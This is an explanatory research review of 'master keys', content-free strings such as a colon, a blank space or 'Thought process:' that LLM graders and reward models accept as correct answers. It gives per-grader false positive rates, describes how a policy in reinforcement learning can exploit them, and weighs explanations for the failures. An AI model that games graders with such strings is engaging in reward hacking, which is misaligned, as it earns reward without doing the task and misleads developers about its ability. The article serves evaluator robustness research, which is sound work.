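# Master keys: content-free strings that raise the scores of reward models and LLM graders

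## How learned evaluators score text, and what counts as a content-free trigger

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output serves as a score for text. Developers use such models to compare chatbots, filter data and supply the reward when training a new language model. Some learned evaluators give high scores to text with no meaningful content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a range of language models whether a response to a problem agreed with the known correct answer. Many of the models often returned YES when the response was a single colon, a blank space or the words "Thought process:". The researchers named these strings master keys. A master key is a short string without task content that an evaluator of this kind accepts as a correct answer to many questions.

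The fault matters mainly because developers train models on the scores, and training pushes a model towards whatever the evaluator rewards.

### Why developers let models do the grading

Human graders came first, and researchers still often treat their verdicts as the standard. Researchers look for replacements because human annotation takes time and money and is hard to scale up, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLMs-as-Judges*. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem, for a total of 76,800 responses. At one minute per response, a person would need 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks, to grade a single run, and the main experiment had 36 runs.

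An ordinary program can grade responses if every question has a short known answer. It extracts the final answer from the response, standardises the notation and compares the result with the correct answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs of this kind on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, since fixed rules easily miss equivalent forms, such as 0.5π and 90° for the same angle, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. That share fell as the models that wrote the answers got stronger, and it dropped below 60% on general science questions.

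Some checker failures come from sloppy engineering. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and found that four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default configuration of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a trailing full stop was often enough to cause a rejection. Better string cleaning would fix these failures, so they are a weak argument for using a model. Failures caused by differences in unit or wording are a stronger one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule-based checker with 13 model-based ones, and found that a strong model made the most difference to training where the answers were hard to check. Open-ended work such as creative writing has no ground truth to match against, as Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues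 (2026) note in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

Large developers have also used models as graders. The Chinese company MiniMax used a model as the checker in some of the training for *MiniMax-M1* (2025), because rule-based programs were inaccurate on diverse answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes three sources of reward: fixed rules, a model that compares the response with a correct answer, and a model trained on human preferences. For its later vision models, the team again gave a judge model the correct answer, to avoid penalising valid responses in odd formats (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose developers report a model-based reward for tasks that are hard to verify.

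### Scalar reward models and graders

The Qwen3 example contains both kinds of learned evaluator. A scalar reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y), which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, defines as an indication of the response's quality. The usual training data are human choices. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the model until the preferred responses tend to score higher. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

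σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself and there is no built-in line between a pass and a fail. For a scalar reward model, then, the error to look for is an empty response that outscores a real answer to the same prompt.

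A grader is a language model that receives its task in words. In the setting that researchers have studied most, it gets a question q, a reference answer a\* (the known correct answer) and a response o, and it returns a verdict. Zhao and colleagues write this as

J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO},

with a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. In practice a program pastes the three texts into a fixed template, the grader generates some text, and the program looks for the verdict in it. Here is an invented template, with a colon in the response slot:

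```
Question: A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours.
What is its average speed in km/h?
Reference answer: 72
Response: :
Does the response give the same final answer as the
reference answer? Reply YES or NO.
```

The right verdict is NO. If the grader returns YES, the colon gets the same score as a full, correct solution. The grader can avoid this mistake without working out the speed, because the prompt already contains the 72. Real prompts are longer and often more careful. The one in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instructs the grader to treat the reference answer as authoritative and not to dispute it by attempting the problem. It also lists a missing final answer as a reason to fail the response.

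Graders also differ in whether they write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the grader gives a mark from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer, and a program rescales the mark to a reward between 0 and 1. Other graders pick the better of two responses. In the literature, "LLM judge", "model-based verifier" and "generative reward model" all refer to a grader in the sense used here.

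### What training does with the score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a language model's response if it matches a reference answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to each problem, and a program or a grader gives each one a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above their group's average more probable and those below it less probable. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, a rewarded response gets more weight when success is rarer. By the formula that Lyu and colleagues give, in a group of eight, a response that alone earns the reward gets a weight of about 2.5, against about 0.35 when seven of the eight earn it. A colon could therefore get the larger weight if the problem is too hard for the policy and the grader wrongly accepts the colon as the only correct response. In a benchmark of 1,000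 questions, that error would raise a model's score by a tenth of a percentage point without changing the model. In training, it makes the colon more probable on the next problem, where the grader may well accept it again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers with deliberate faults. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning. Checkers that accepted wrong answers with a certain feature could stop the policy from improving or make it much worse, even when such acceptances were very rare at the start. Exploiting a fault like this is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without doing the task. At worst, it ends in collapse, where the policy stops solving problems altogether.

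### Counting wrong acceptances

The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of questions on which a grader accepts a response that is not correct. For one fixed string s and N questions it is

FPR(s) = (number of questions with J(q, a\*, s) = YES) / N.

Content-free strings are convenient to test because nobody has to label the data by hand. A colon doesn't answer any of the questions, so every YES from the grader is an error. Lyu and colleagues, for example, ran each of their strings against the same 471 mathematics problems.

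Results for several strings can be summarized in more than one way, and the choice can change the headline number by a large factor. The table below shows invented verdicts for four strings and five questions.

| Response | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ":" | YES | no | no | no | no | 20% |
| "Solution" | YES | YES | no | no | no | 40% |
| "Thought process:" | no | no | no | YES | no | 20% |
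| blank space | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| at least one of the four | YES | YES | no | YES | no | 60% |

For these twenty verdicts, the average rate is 20%, the worst-string rate is 40%, and the any-of-K rate, which is the share of questions on which at least one of the K strings succeeds, is 60%. The worst-string rate is probably the most relevant to training, because a policy can settle on whichever string scores highest. The any-of-K rate applies when someone can try every string on every question. It is never lower than the rate of the most successful single string, and adding strings can raise it but not lower it, so an any-of-10 rate from one paper and an any-of-100 rate from another are not comparable. The average is useful for ranking graders on a fixed list of strings, but a few harmless strings will lower it and hide a dangerous one.

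The same caution applies to rates for a whole family of strings. Huang and colleagues drew a random string from each family for each question, so their rates describe the family as a whole. Lyu and colleagues instead used one fixed string per family, and found that a single string's false positive rate could differ from its family's mean by up to 67 percentage points.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a grader's vulnerability to master keys because they use the kinds of responses that models normally write. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model, agreed closely with human graders on 500 such responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The same model accepted master keys on a large share of questions.

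Where the tester puts the string also matters. In a replacement test, the string is the whole response, like the colon in the template above. Zhao and colleagues tested their ten master keys this way. In an append test, the tester adds the string to a complete but wrong solution. The right verdict is NO in both tests, but an append test needs a baseline because the grader may accept some of the wrong solutions even without the string. Only the increase over that baseline is due to the string.

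Strings seem to fool graders less often when they are appended to a response than when they replace it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes work in which strings found by automated search pushed the FPR above 90% on 22 of 24 pairs of grader and dataset, which the review treats as an upper bound. Realistic appended strings produced FPRs of 27.5% to 58% on graders built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models. A high FPR under replacement means that a policy can earn reward without attempting the problem, while a high FPR under appending means that it can keep writing solutions and be rewarded for wrong ones. A developer would find the second behavior harder to spot in the training logs.

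### Empty strings, preferences and instructions

A content-free string is a response that states no answer and does not depend on the question. Zhao and colleagues divide theirs into non-word symbols, such as a full stop or a colon, and reasoning openers, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

Graders also have general preferences, such as for long responses or a confident tone. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite position bias, where the verdict depends on the order in which the grader receives the candidates. Such preferences are well enough known that benchmark designers correct for them. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) mentions one benchmark that adjusts its scores for length and another that adjusts for length and for headings, lists and bold text. These preferences can influence the choice between real answers, but they do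 not by themselves explain why a grader would accept a colon as correct when the answer is 72.

A response can contain instructions that the grader follows as if they came from the developer. This is usually called prompt injection, and it is a different kind of security problem from a content-free trigger such as a colon, which contains no instructions.

There is some evidence that vulnerability to injected instructions and vulnerability to content-free symbols are separate weaknesses, so a grader that resists one can still accept the other. Huang and colleagues tested both on the same graders. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the symbols and 0.2% of the instructions, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 3.4% and 11.5%, respectively. Both models date from 2024, so these figures may not describe current graders.

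Content-free triggers still overlap with other ways of raising a score. Huang and colleagues include responses that merely assert that the answer is correct. These have no task content, but their tone is confident, and a grader might treat them as a hint about what verdict to give. Long gibberish is also empty, but could benefit from a preference for length. "Thought process:" may work because it looks like the beginning of a careful solution, in which case the grader is favoring the look of reasoning even when no reasoning is present. A bare colon or a blank space is the clearest case, since it has no tone, length or command that could account for a YES.

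## The 2025 experiment: ten empty answers, twelve graders, five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab, Princeton University and the University of Virginia came across master keys when a training run went wrong. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote little except the opening words of a solution, but the grader still rewarded it. To test whether other graders had the same fault, the researchers submitted openers the policy had produced, translations and individual punctuation marks, each as the answer to thousands of questions. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, covers eleven graders. A later revision added a twelfth and left the earlier rates unchanged.

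### Strings, questions and instructions

Four of the ten content-free strings are symbols: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are English reasoning openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The other three serve as equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese (解), Japanese (かいせつ) and Spanish ("Respuesta"), though the Japanese word is closer to "explanation" and the Spanish one to "answer".

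The English openers came from the failed run, where the policy learned to write them because its grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them. That model is also one of the twelve graders in the experiment, so its high rates on these strings partly reflect how the researchers found them. The other graders had no part in the run, so this doesn't affect their rates.

The questions came from five test sets:

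| Test set | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | factual and commonsense questions from many subjects | 6,000 |
| NaturalReasoning (subset) | open-domain questions, often with long reference answers | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | grade-school arithmetic | 1,319 |
| MATH | high-school mathematics | 5,000 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | problems from a US mathematics competition | 933 |

That makes 18,252 questions. Each grader judged ten strings per question, for a total of 182,520 verdicts, so chance has little effect on the rates. Even on AIME, the smallest set, the standard error of a single rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

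Seven of the graders are general-purpose language models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA3. All date from 2024 except Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025. The other five are specialised graders, which their developers trained to compare responses with reference answers. Three of these (Multi-sub RM, General-Verifier and Omni-Judge) already existed. Zhao and colleagues trained the remaining two, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, to resist master keys.

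Every general-purpose model got the same prompt, with instructions to judge whether the final answer in a "solution process" matches the reference answer and to output only YES or NO. The prompt also lists the forms a reference answer can take and requires a NO if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A colon contains no final answer and is plainly incomplete, so vague instructions can't explain a YES. The specialised graders ran with their own default prompts, some of which are just as explicit. The prompt for Multi-sub RM has the same rule about unclear solutions, and the one for General-Verifier includes an instruction not to solve the question.

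The researchers set the temperature to 0, so that each grader always produced its most probable output, and collected one verdict for each pair of question and string.

### False positive rates by grader

Each grader has fifty false positive rates, one for each combination of string and test set. In the table below, the average gives the five test sets equal weight, and the worst rate is the highest of the fifty.

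| Grader | Average FPR | Worst FPR | Where the worst rate occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject |
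| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | "Respuesta", NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | colon, NaturalReasoning |

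Three open models (the two LLaMA3s and Qwen2.5-72B) accept an empty answer more than half the time. The next group, from GPT-4o down to o1, accepts one on roughly 6% to 15% of questions, but their worst rates range from 31% to 87%. Only Multi-sub RM and the two Master-RMs have low rates in both columns.

If a policy answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions with "Thought process:", Qwen2.5-72B would mark about 1,199 of the answers correct, since it accepts this string on 90.9% of the questions. GPT-4o, at 21.1%, would accept about 278, o1 about 448, Claude 4 Sonnet about 34, and Multi-sub RM none. The first version of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025), a study of answer checkers, reports a score of 88.2% on the same benchmark for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote actual solutions that a rule-based program checked. A leaderboard that used Qwen2.5-72B as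 its only grader could therefore rank the policy above a model that tries to solve the problems.

The revised paper has some evidence that the worst graders don't just answer YES to everything. On VerifyBench, a public collection of model responses with known correct verdicts, LLaMA3-70B gave the right verdict 92.5% of the time, which it could hardly do if it never rejected anything. Qwen2.5-72B (94.30%) and GPT-4o (94.15%) are practically tied on these ordinary responses, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepts master keys more than four times as often. General-Verifier scored only 67.65% on VerifyBench but has a lower average FPR than GPT-4o.

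The experiment would still have been better with a control, such as a wrong number submitted as the whole response to the same questions. That would show how much of each rate is due to the string's lack of content and how much to a general tendency to output YES for short responses.

### Each grader has its own weak spots

The averages hide how differently the graders fail. Here are the average rates by test set for six of them, again over all ten strings:

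| Grader | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% |

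o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both look nearly immune on the Multi-subject questions, but they have different weaknesses on mathematics. o1 is weakest on GSM8K, the easiest of the three mathematics sets, and accepts almost none of the empty answers on AIME, the hardest. Claude 4 Sonnet does fairly well on GSM8K but badly on MATH and AIME. The contrast is sharpest for the blank space, which Claude 4 Sonnet accepts on 57.7% of the MATH problems (about 2,885) and 0.0% of the Multi-subject questions. Testing only the 6,000 Multi-subject questions would have led to the wrong conclusion despite the large sample.

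Because the test sets differ so much, the overall average also depends on how one weights them. The published averages count every test set equally. Counting every question equally instead lowers Claude 4 Sonnet's average from 12.4% to about 9.7%, because AIME has so few problems, and raises GPT-4o's from 14.6% to about 15.5%. The gap between the two graders then grows from 2.2 percentage points to about 5.8.

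The strings don't have a fixed order of strength either. "Let's solve this problem step by step." is the most successful of the ten against GPT-4o on all three mathematics sets. Against LLaMA3-70B, it is the least successful on MATH and AIME, though it still succeeds 70.0% and 61.0% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepts the blank space and the colon on MATH more often than any of the worded strings. Qwen2.5-72B accepts a blank space on 17.9% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 90.9%.

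Similar-looking punctuation marks can also have very different effects. GPT-4o accepts a comma on 0.3% of GSM8K questions (about four) and a colon on 24.4% (about 322). Acceptance rates for the translations vary as much. On the same questions, GPT-4o accepts "Solution" 40.1% of the time and 解 25.0%, but "Respuesta" only 1.9% and かいせつ 0.5%. A test using only the comma and the Spanish word would have found almost no problem with GPT-4o. This pattern would have been hard to predict from the strings alone, so testing just two or three strings is rather poor protection.

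Excluding the Master-RMs, the three specialised graders do better than the seven general-purpose models, with a mean rate of 8.4% against 38.6%. Most of that gap comes from the two LLaMA3s and Qwen2.5-72B. The other four general-purpose models average 11.4%.

General-Verifier accepts the empty answers only 9.7% of the time on average, but it accepts some of them far more often. On AIME, it rejects the full stop on every problem and accepts "Solution" on just one of the 933 (0.1%), yet it accepts "Thought process:" on about 812 (87.0%). On MATH, it accepts the comma on 1.6% of problems and the blank space on 66.8%. Judged by its worst string, General-Verifier is closer to the LLaMA3 models than its average suggests. Omni-Judge has a milder version of the same problem. On the Multi-subject questions, it accepts "Thought process:" 54.1% of the time and the blank space 49.9%, but "Respuesta"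 only 0.2%.

Multi-sub RM is the best of the graders that existed before the study. Its rates are at or near zero on all three mathematics sets. Its failures are on NaturalReasoning, where it accepts the blank space, the colon and "Thought process:" on about 11% of questions each. Both Master-RMs also have their worst rates on NaturalReasoning. This may be because the reference answers there are often longer and less precise than a number, which leaves a grader less to check a response against.

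### Variants of the keys

Zhao and colleagues tried six more strings on GPT-4o, two for each of the three English openers, to check whether the original ten worked only because of quirks in particular models' training data, which a developer could patch one at a time. They did not choose the six for their success against the grader.

The closest variants did nearly as well as the originals. Averaged over the five test sets, GPT-4o accepted the original "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 34.8% of questions, "Let's do this step by step." on 32.4%, and "Let me solve it step by step." on 28.3%. On GSM8K, "Let's do this step by step." reached 50.0%, close to the original's 53.6%. Adding a colon to "Solution" lowered its average only from 29.8% to 25.4%.

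Other variants lost most of their effect. "The solution" averages 7.0%, less than a quarter of the rate for "Solution". "Thought process:" averages 19.0%, while its variants "mental process" and "Thought experiment" average 7.6% and 6.4%. The phrases that kept their strength are ones that someone might use to begin a written solution. Hardly anyone would begin one with "Thought experiment", although it shares a word with the original. Six strings and one grader are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that GPT-4o responds to the type of phrase more than to its exact wording. Even the weak variants can do harm, since GPT-4o accepts "Thought experiment" on 14.4% of the NaturalReasoning questions.

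So the ten keys are examples from a larger family. A filter that rejects only those ten strings would leave GPT-4o vulnerable to similar phrases, which a policy can produce on its own during training.

### A parallel test on mathematical graders

Huang and colleagues published a similar test in May 2025, a few weeks before the first version of the master-key paper. They tested only mathematics, trying thirteen families of bad answers on 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a training collection. Two of the families are empty in the sense used here. One consists of single symbols, such as a comma, a hyphen or a curly bracket, and the other is gibberish, a random string of 1,000 characters. Most of the remaining families either assert that the answer is correct or give the grader instructions, sometimes embedded in web-page code or written in unusual lettering.

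The first version of the study covers ten graders with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The final version, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, covers sixteen graders with up to 72 billion. The table gives the rates for the two families of empty answers on some of these graders.

| Grader | Single symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% |
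| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Alibaba's specialised mathematics models are much worse at rejecting empty answers than its ordinary models of the same size, so skill at mathematics evidently doesn't carry over to noticing that an answer is missing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepts symbols more than three times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematics model accepts them 18.9% of the time and the ordinary model 0.4%.

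Training a model as a grader had mixed effects. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further as a grader. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that the extra training improved its accuracy on ordinary responses. But it accepted symbols more often, 29.5% of the time instead of 23.6%, and gibberish about half as often. The two xVerify models, which other developers had trained to output a verdict without reasoning, accepted almost nothing.

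Both papers report that many graders accept empty answers, but their results for Qwen2.5-72B conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that on the MATH problems it accepted a full stop 78.6% of the time, a comma 77.3% and a colon 86.6%. Huang and colleagues found that the same model accepted symbols on mathematics problems 0.4% of the time.

The most likely explanation is the prompt. Huang and colleagues gave the general-purpose models only the reference answer and the response, without the question, and their prompt listed a nonsensical answer, such as a random string, as a reason for rejection. It also let the models reason before giving a verdict, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked for a single word. General-Verifier provides a rough check, because it was given the question in both studies. Its results are much closer together: 5.9% for symbols in one study, and in the other 1.3% for a full stop,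 1.6% for a comma and 8.3% for a colon on MATH. The problems and the exact symbols differ between the studies, so the comparison is not clean, but it is consistent with the missing question being the cause.

If that is right, the 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B depends on the particular prompt used as well as on the model, and so does every other number in the main table.

### Limits of the experiment

Comparisons between graders also depend on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues used one main prompt for all the general-purpose models, which makes comparisons among them fair, but each specialised grader had its own. For instance, Multi-sub RM was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, and its average rate is 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the prompt and some from the training, and the main table doesn't show how much each contributes.

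In this experiment the strings always replaced the whole solution, so the rates may not hold for strings added to full but wrong solutions. The rates also apply only when the grader receives the entire response. Many training programs instead extract the final answer and pass on only that, and they would find nothing to extract from "Thought process:". Extraction gives limited protection, however, because a policy can put a meaningless symbol where the answer belongs. Huang and colleagues tested this, and several of their graders accepted the symbol on at least a quarter of the problems.

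A table of false positive rates also doesn't show which string a policy would learn to use. In later experiments by Lyu and colleagues, some policies settled on a pattern that the grader accepted 61% of the time rather than one it accepted 90% of the time, because they were much more likely to write the first pattern from the start. The worst rate in the main table therefore indicates what could happen in training but doesn't predict what will.

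Finally, the models are old. Developers have since replaced all seven general-purpose graders, and applying the rates for GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet to their successors would require a new test. Repeating the original test exactly could also be difficult. The paper identifies Claude 4 Sonnet by a dated release, but for GPT-4o and o1 it gives "2025-01-01-preview", which looks like an API version and would not identify which release of each model was used.

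## Why a grader says yes to an answer that is not there

No experiment has established why a grader accepts a colon as the answer to a mathematics problem. There are three main explanations. The grader may solve the problem itself and compare its result with the reference answer. It may invent an answer for the student. Or it may have learned from its training data that text like "Solution" usually comes with a correct answer. The evidence for the first explanation is fairly good when the grader reasons in writing before its verdict. For graders that answer in one word, none of the three explanations fits all the data.

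### A one-word verdict is a difference between two scores

The main prompt in the master-key experiment asked for YES or NO and nothing else. To produce a word, a language model combines information from the whole prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and uses that state to compute a score for every possible next word. Only two of the scores matter for the verdict. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the decision as

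F = z_NO − z_YES,

where z_NO and z_YES are the scores for the two words. The grader outputs NO if F is positive and YES if it is negative. Suppose that a colon, submitted as the answer to the train problem from earlier, leads to scores of 14.1 for NO and 14.3 for YES. Then F is −0.2 and the colon earns the full reward, although the model rates YES as only slightly more probable than NO (about 55% to 45%).

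This calculation has no separate step that checks whether the response contains an answer. The question, the reference answer, the instructions and the response all influence the same two scores. If the rest of the prompt looks like a correctly solved problem, that may be enough to raise the score for YES above the score for NO.

### What each explanation predicts

The self-solving explanation comes from Zhao and colleagues, who noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes ignored the instruction to compare the response with the reference answer. Instead, it solved the question itself and compared its own result with the reference answer. In the train problem, such a grader would divide 180 by 2.5, get 72, see that this matches the reference answer and output YES without using the response. The researchers rarely saw other models do this, but they suspect that large models have the same tendency.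 If they are right, a grader should accept every content-free string at about the same rate. It should also make the mistake only when it is given the question, and more often on easy problems, because it can solve them.

A grader can also make the slightly different mistake of inventing an answer, by solving the problem itself or copying the reference, and then treating the result as if the student had given it. Some training logs contain examples of this. The prompt can encourage it, too. The template for Omni-Judge, one of the specialised graders, requires the model to write the student's final answer under a heading before judging it, but when the response is only a colon, there is no answer to write. A one-word verdict doesn't reveal whether the grader invented an answer, so the main experiment can't show how often this happened.

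The association explanation is that graders learned to link these strings with correct answers, because in their training data a line that reads "Solution" probably has a correct solution below it more often than not. Huang and colleagues suggest that graders that write text before their verdict easily pick up such stylistic cues. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Chinese 解 works partly because it is common in question-and-answer data. Neither group checked the training data. If this explanation is right, the wording should matter a lot, and the most effective strings should be those that often begin real solutions.

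How much the wording matters depends on the problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepts each of the ten strings between 77.2% and 90.9% of the time, roughly what we would expect from self-solving. On AIME, its rates range from 12.9% for the Japanese opener to 90.9% for "Solution". Self-solving alone can't produce this spread, since the problems and the grader's ability to solve them are the same for every string. Association doesn't easily explain the results for the blank space, which is hardly a typical way to begin a solution but is the most successful of the ten strings against both LLaMA3-70B and Claude 4 Sonnet on MATH and on AIME.

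### Removing the question

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on two graders with a prompt that left out the question, so that the grader had only the response and the reference answer. These are the average false positive rates over the ten strings:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
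| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

On GSM8K, the larger model accepted almost nine in ten empty answers, but when the question was removed it accepted none in 13,190 attempts. The question is clearly part of the reason this grader accepts empty answers. A model can't solve a question it doesn't have, so Zhao and colleagues treat the result as partial support for self-solving.

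This support is weaker than it looks. Removing the question prevents the grader from solving it, but also removes the context in which "Solution" looks like the start of an answer, and most of the material from which a grader could invent one. The grader is left with little more than a colon and the number 72, which are easy to tell apart. All three explanations therefore predict some drop. The paper also doesn't report how the graders treated correct answers under the shorter prompt, so part of the drop could come from a general shift towards NO.

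The NaturalReasoning results are the main evidence against the self-solving explanation. Without the question, the grader has nothing to solve, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepts half of the empty answers, and its rate for the colon falls only from 66.7% to 61.7%. The reference answers in this set are often long, and the grader may be approving the reference answer itself, though that is a guess. Their length can't be the whole reason, because the 7B model's rate dropped to 2.3% with the same reference answers.

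The errors that remain in the 7B model look more like association. On MATH without the question, it accepts "Solution" on 22.2% of problems, "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 16.8%, "Thought process:" on 12.1% and the colon on 8.7%. None of the other six strings gets above 0.5%. The three English openers keep much of their effect, while most of the other strings lose theirs. The 72B model doesn't follow this pattern, since its rate for "Let's solve this problem step by step." on MATH falls from 86.1% to 0.2%.

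Leaving out the question doesn't always help either. Lyu and colleagues gave several of their graders a prompt with no question, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems and a single opening curly bracket on 69%. They gave the same prompt to two models from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost nothing. These graders had no problem to solve, so self-solving can't be the only cause of false positives. Zhao and colleagues measured 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on "Thought process:", compared with 86% here. The difference may come from the format, since Lyu and colleagues let the grader write before its verdict, but the problems and the wording of the prompts also differed.

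The question may also account for an apparent effect of training. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues trained as a grader, accepts symbols more often than the model they started from. Lyu and colleagues found an even larger gap for the curly bracket, which the trained version accepted 63% of the time and the original 13%. But in both studies the trained version saw the question and the original did not, so neither comparison can separate the effect of training from the effect of the question.

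### Easy and hard problems

If a grader accepts empty answers because it has solved the problem itself, its false positive rate should be highest on easy problems. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B fit this prediction. Qwen2.5-72B's rate is 87.6% on GSM8K and 54.0% on AIME, which is harder. But LLaMA3-70B's rate is slightly higher on AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%), and Claude 4 Sonnet's rises from 4.7% on GSM8K to 28.2% on AIME.

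LLaMA3-70B is harder to explain. It accepts a blank space as an answer to 95.1% of the AIME problems. If self-solving were the cause, the model would have to solve nearly all of these competition problems without writing down any steps, which is far beyond a model of its generation.

Claude 4 Sonnet's rates are surprising for a different reason. It is the model in which Zhao and colleagues observed self-solving. Perhaps it answers in one word when a problem is easy and works out a solution when the problem is hard. That would explain the rates, but it is speculation, because the paper doesn't report how often the model did this on each test set.

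A looser version of the self-solving explanation would fit LLaMA3-70B better. The grader may only judge whether the reference answer looks like a good answer to the question, which it normally does, without solving anything. Such a grader would need the question but very little mathematical skill, and its errors wouldn't depend much on difficulty. One could test this by giving the grader a colon as the response, along with a wrong reference answer. A grader that had solved the problem should then output NO, while one that only looked for a plausible reference answer would often still output YES, as would one that reacted to the look of the response. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this test.

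The closest published experiment is probably in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which replaced the reference answers in a question-answering test. Graders tended to judge by their own knowledge when the new reference contradicted it, and the errors almost disappeared when the two matched. So graders use their own knowledge in a comparison that shouldn't require any. The study did not test empty answers, however, and recalling a fact is much easier to do in one step than solving a competition problem.

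### Step-by-step grading with a vote

Zhao and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask the grader for a step-by-step comparison before its verdict. They collected five outputs for each response at a temperature of 0.2 and took the majority verdict. Earlier work had found that this makes graders more accurate when they have no reference answer. In this test, the overall false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

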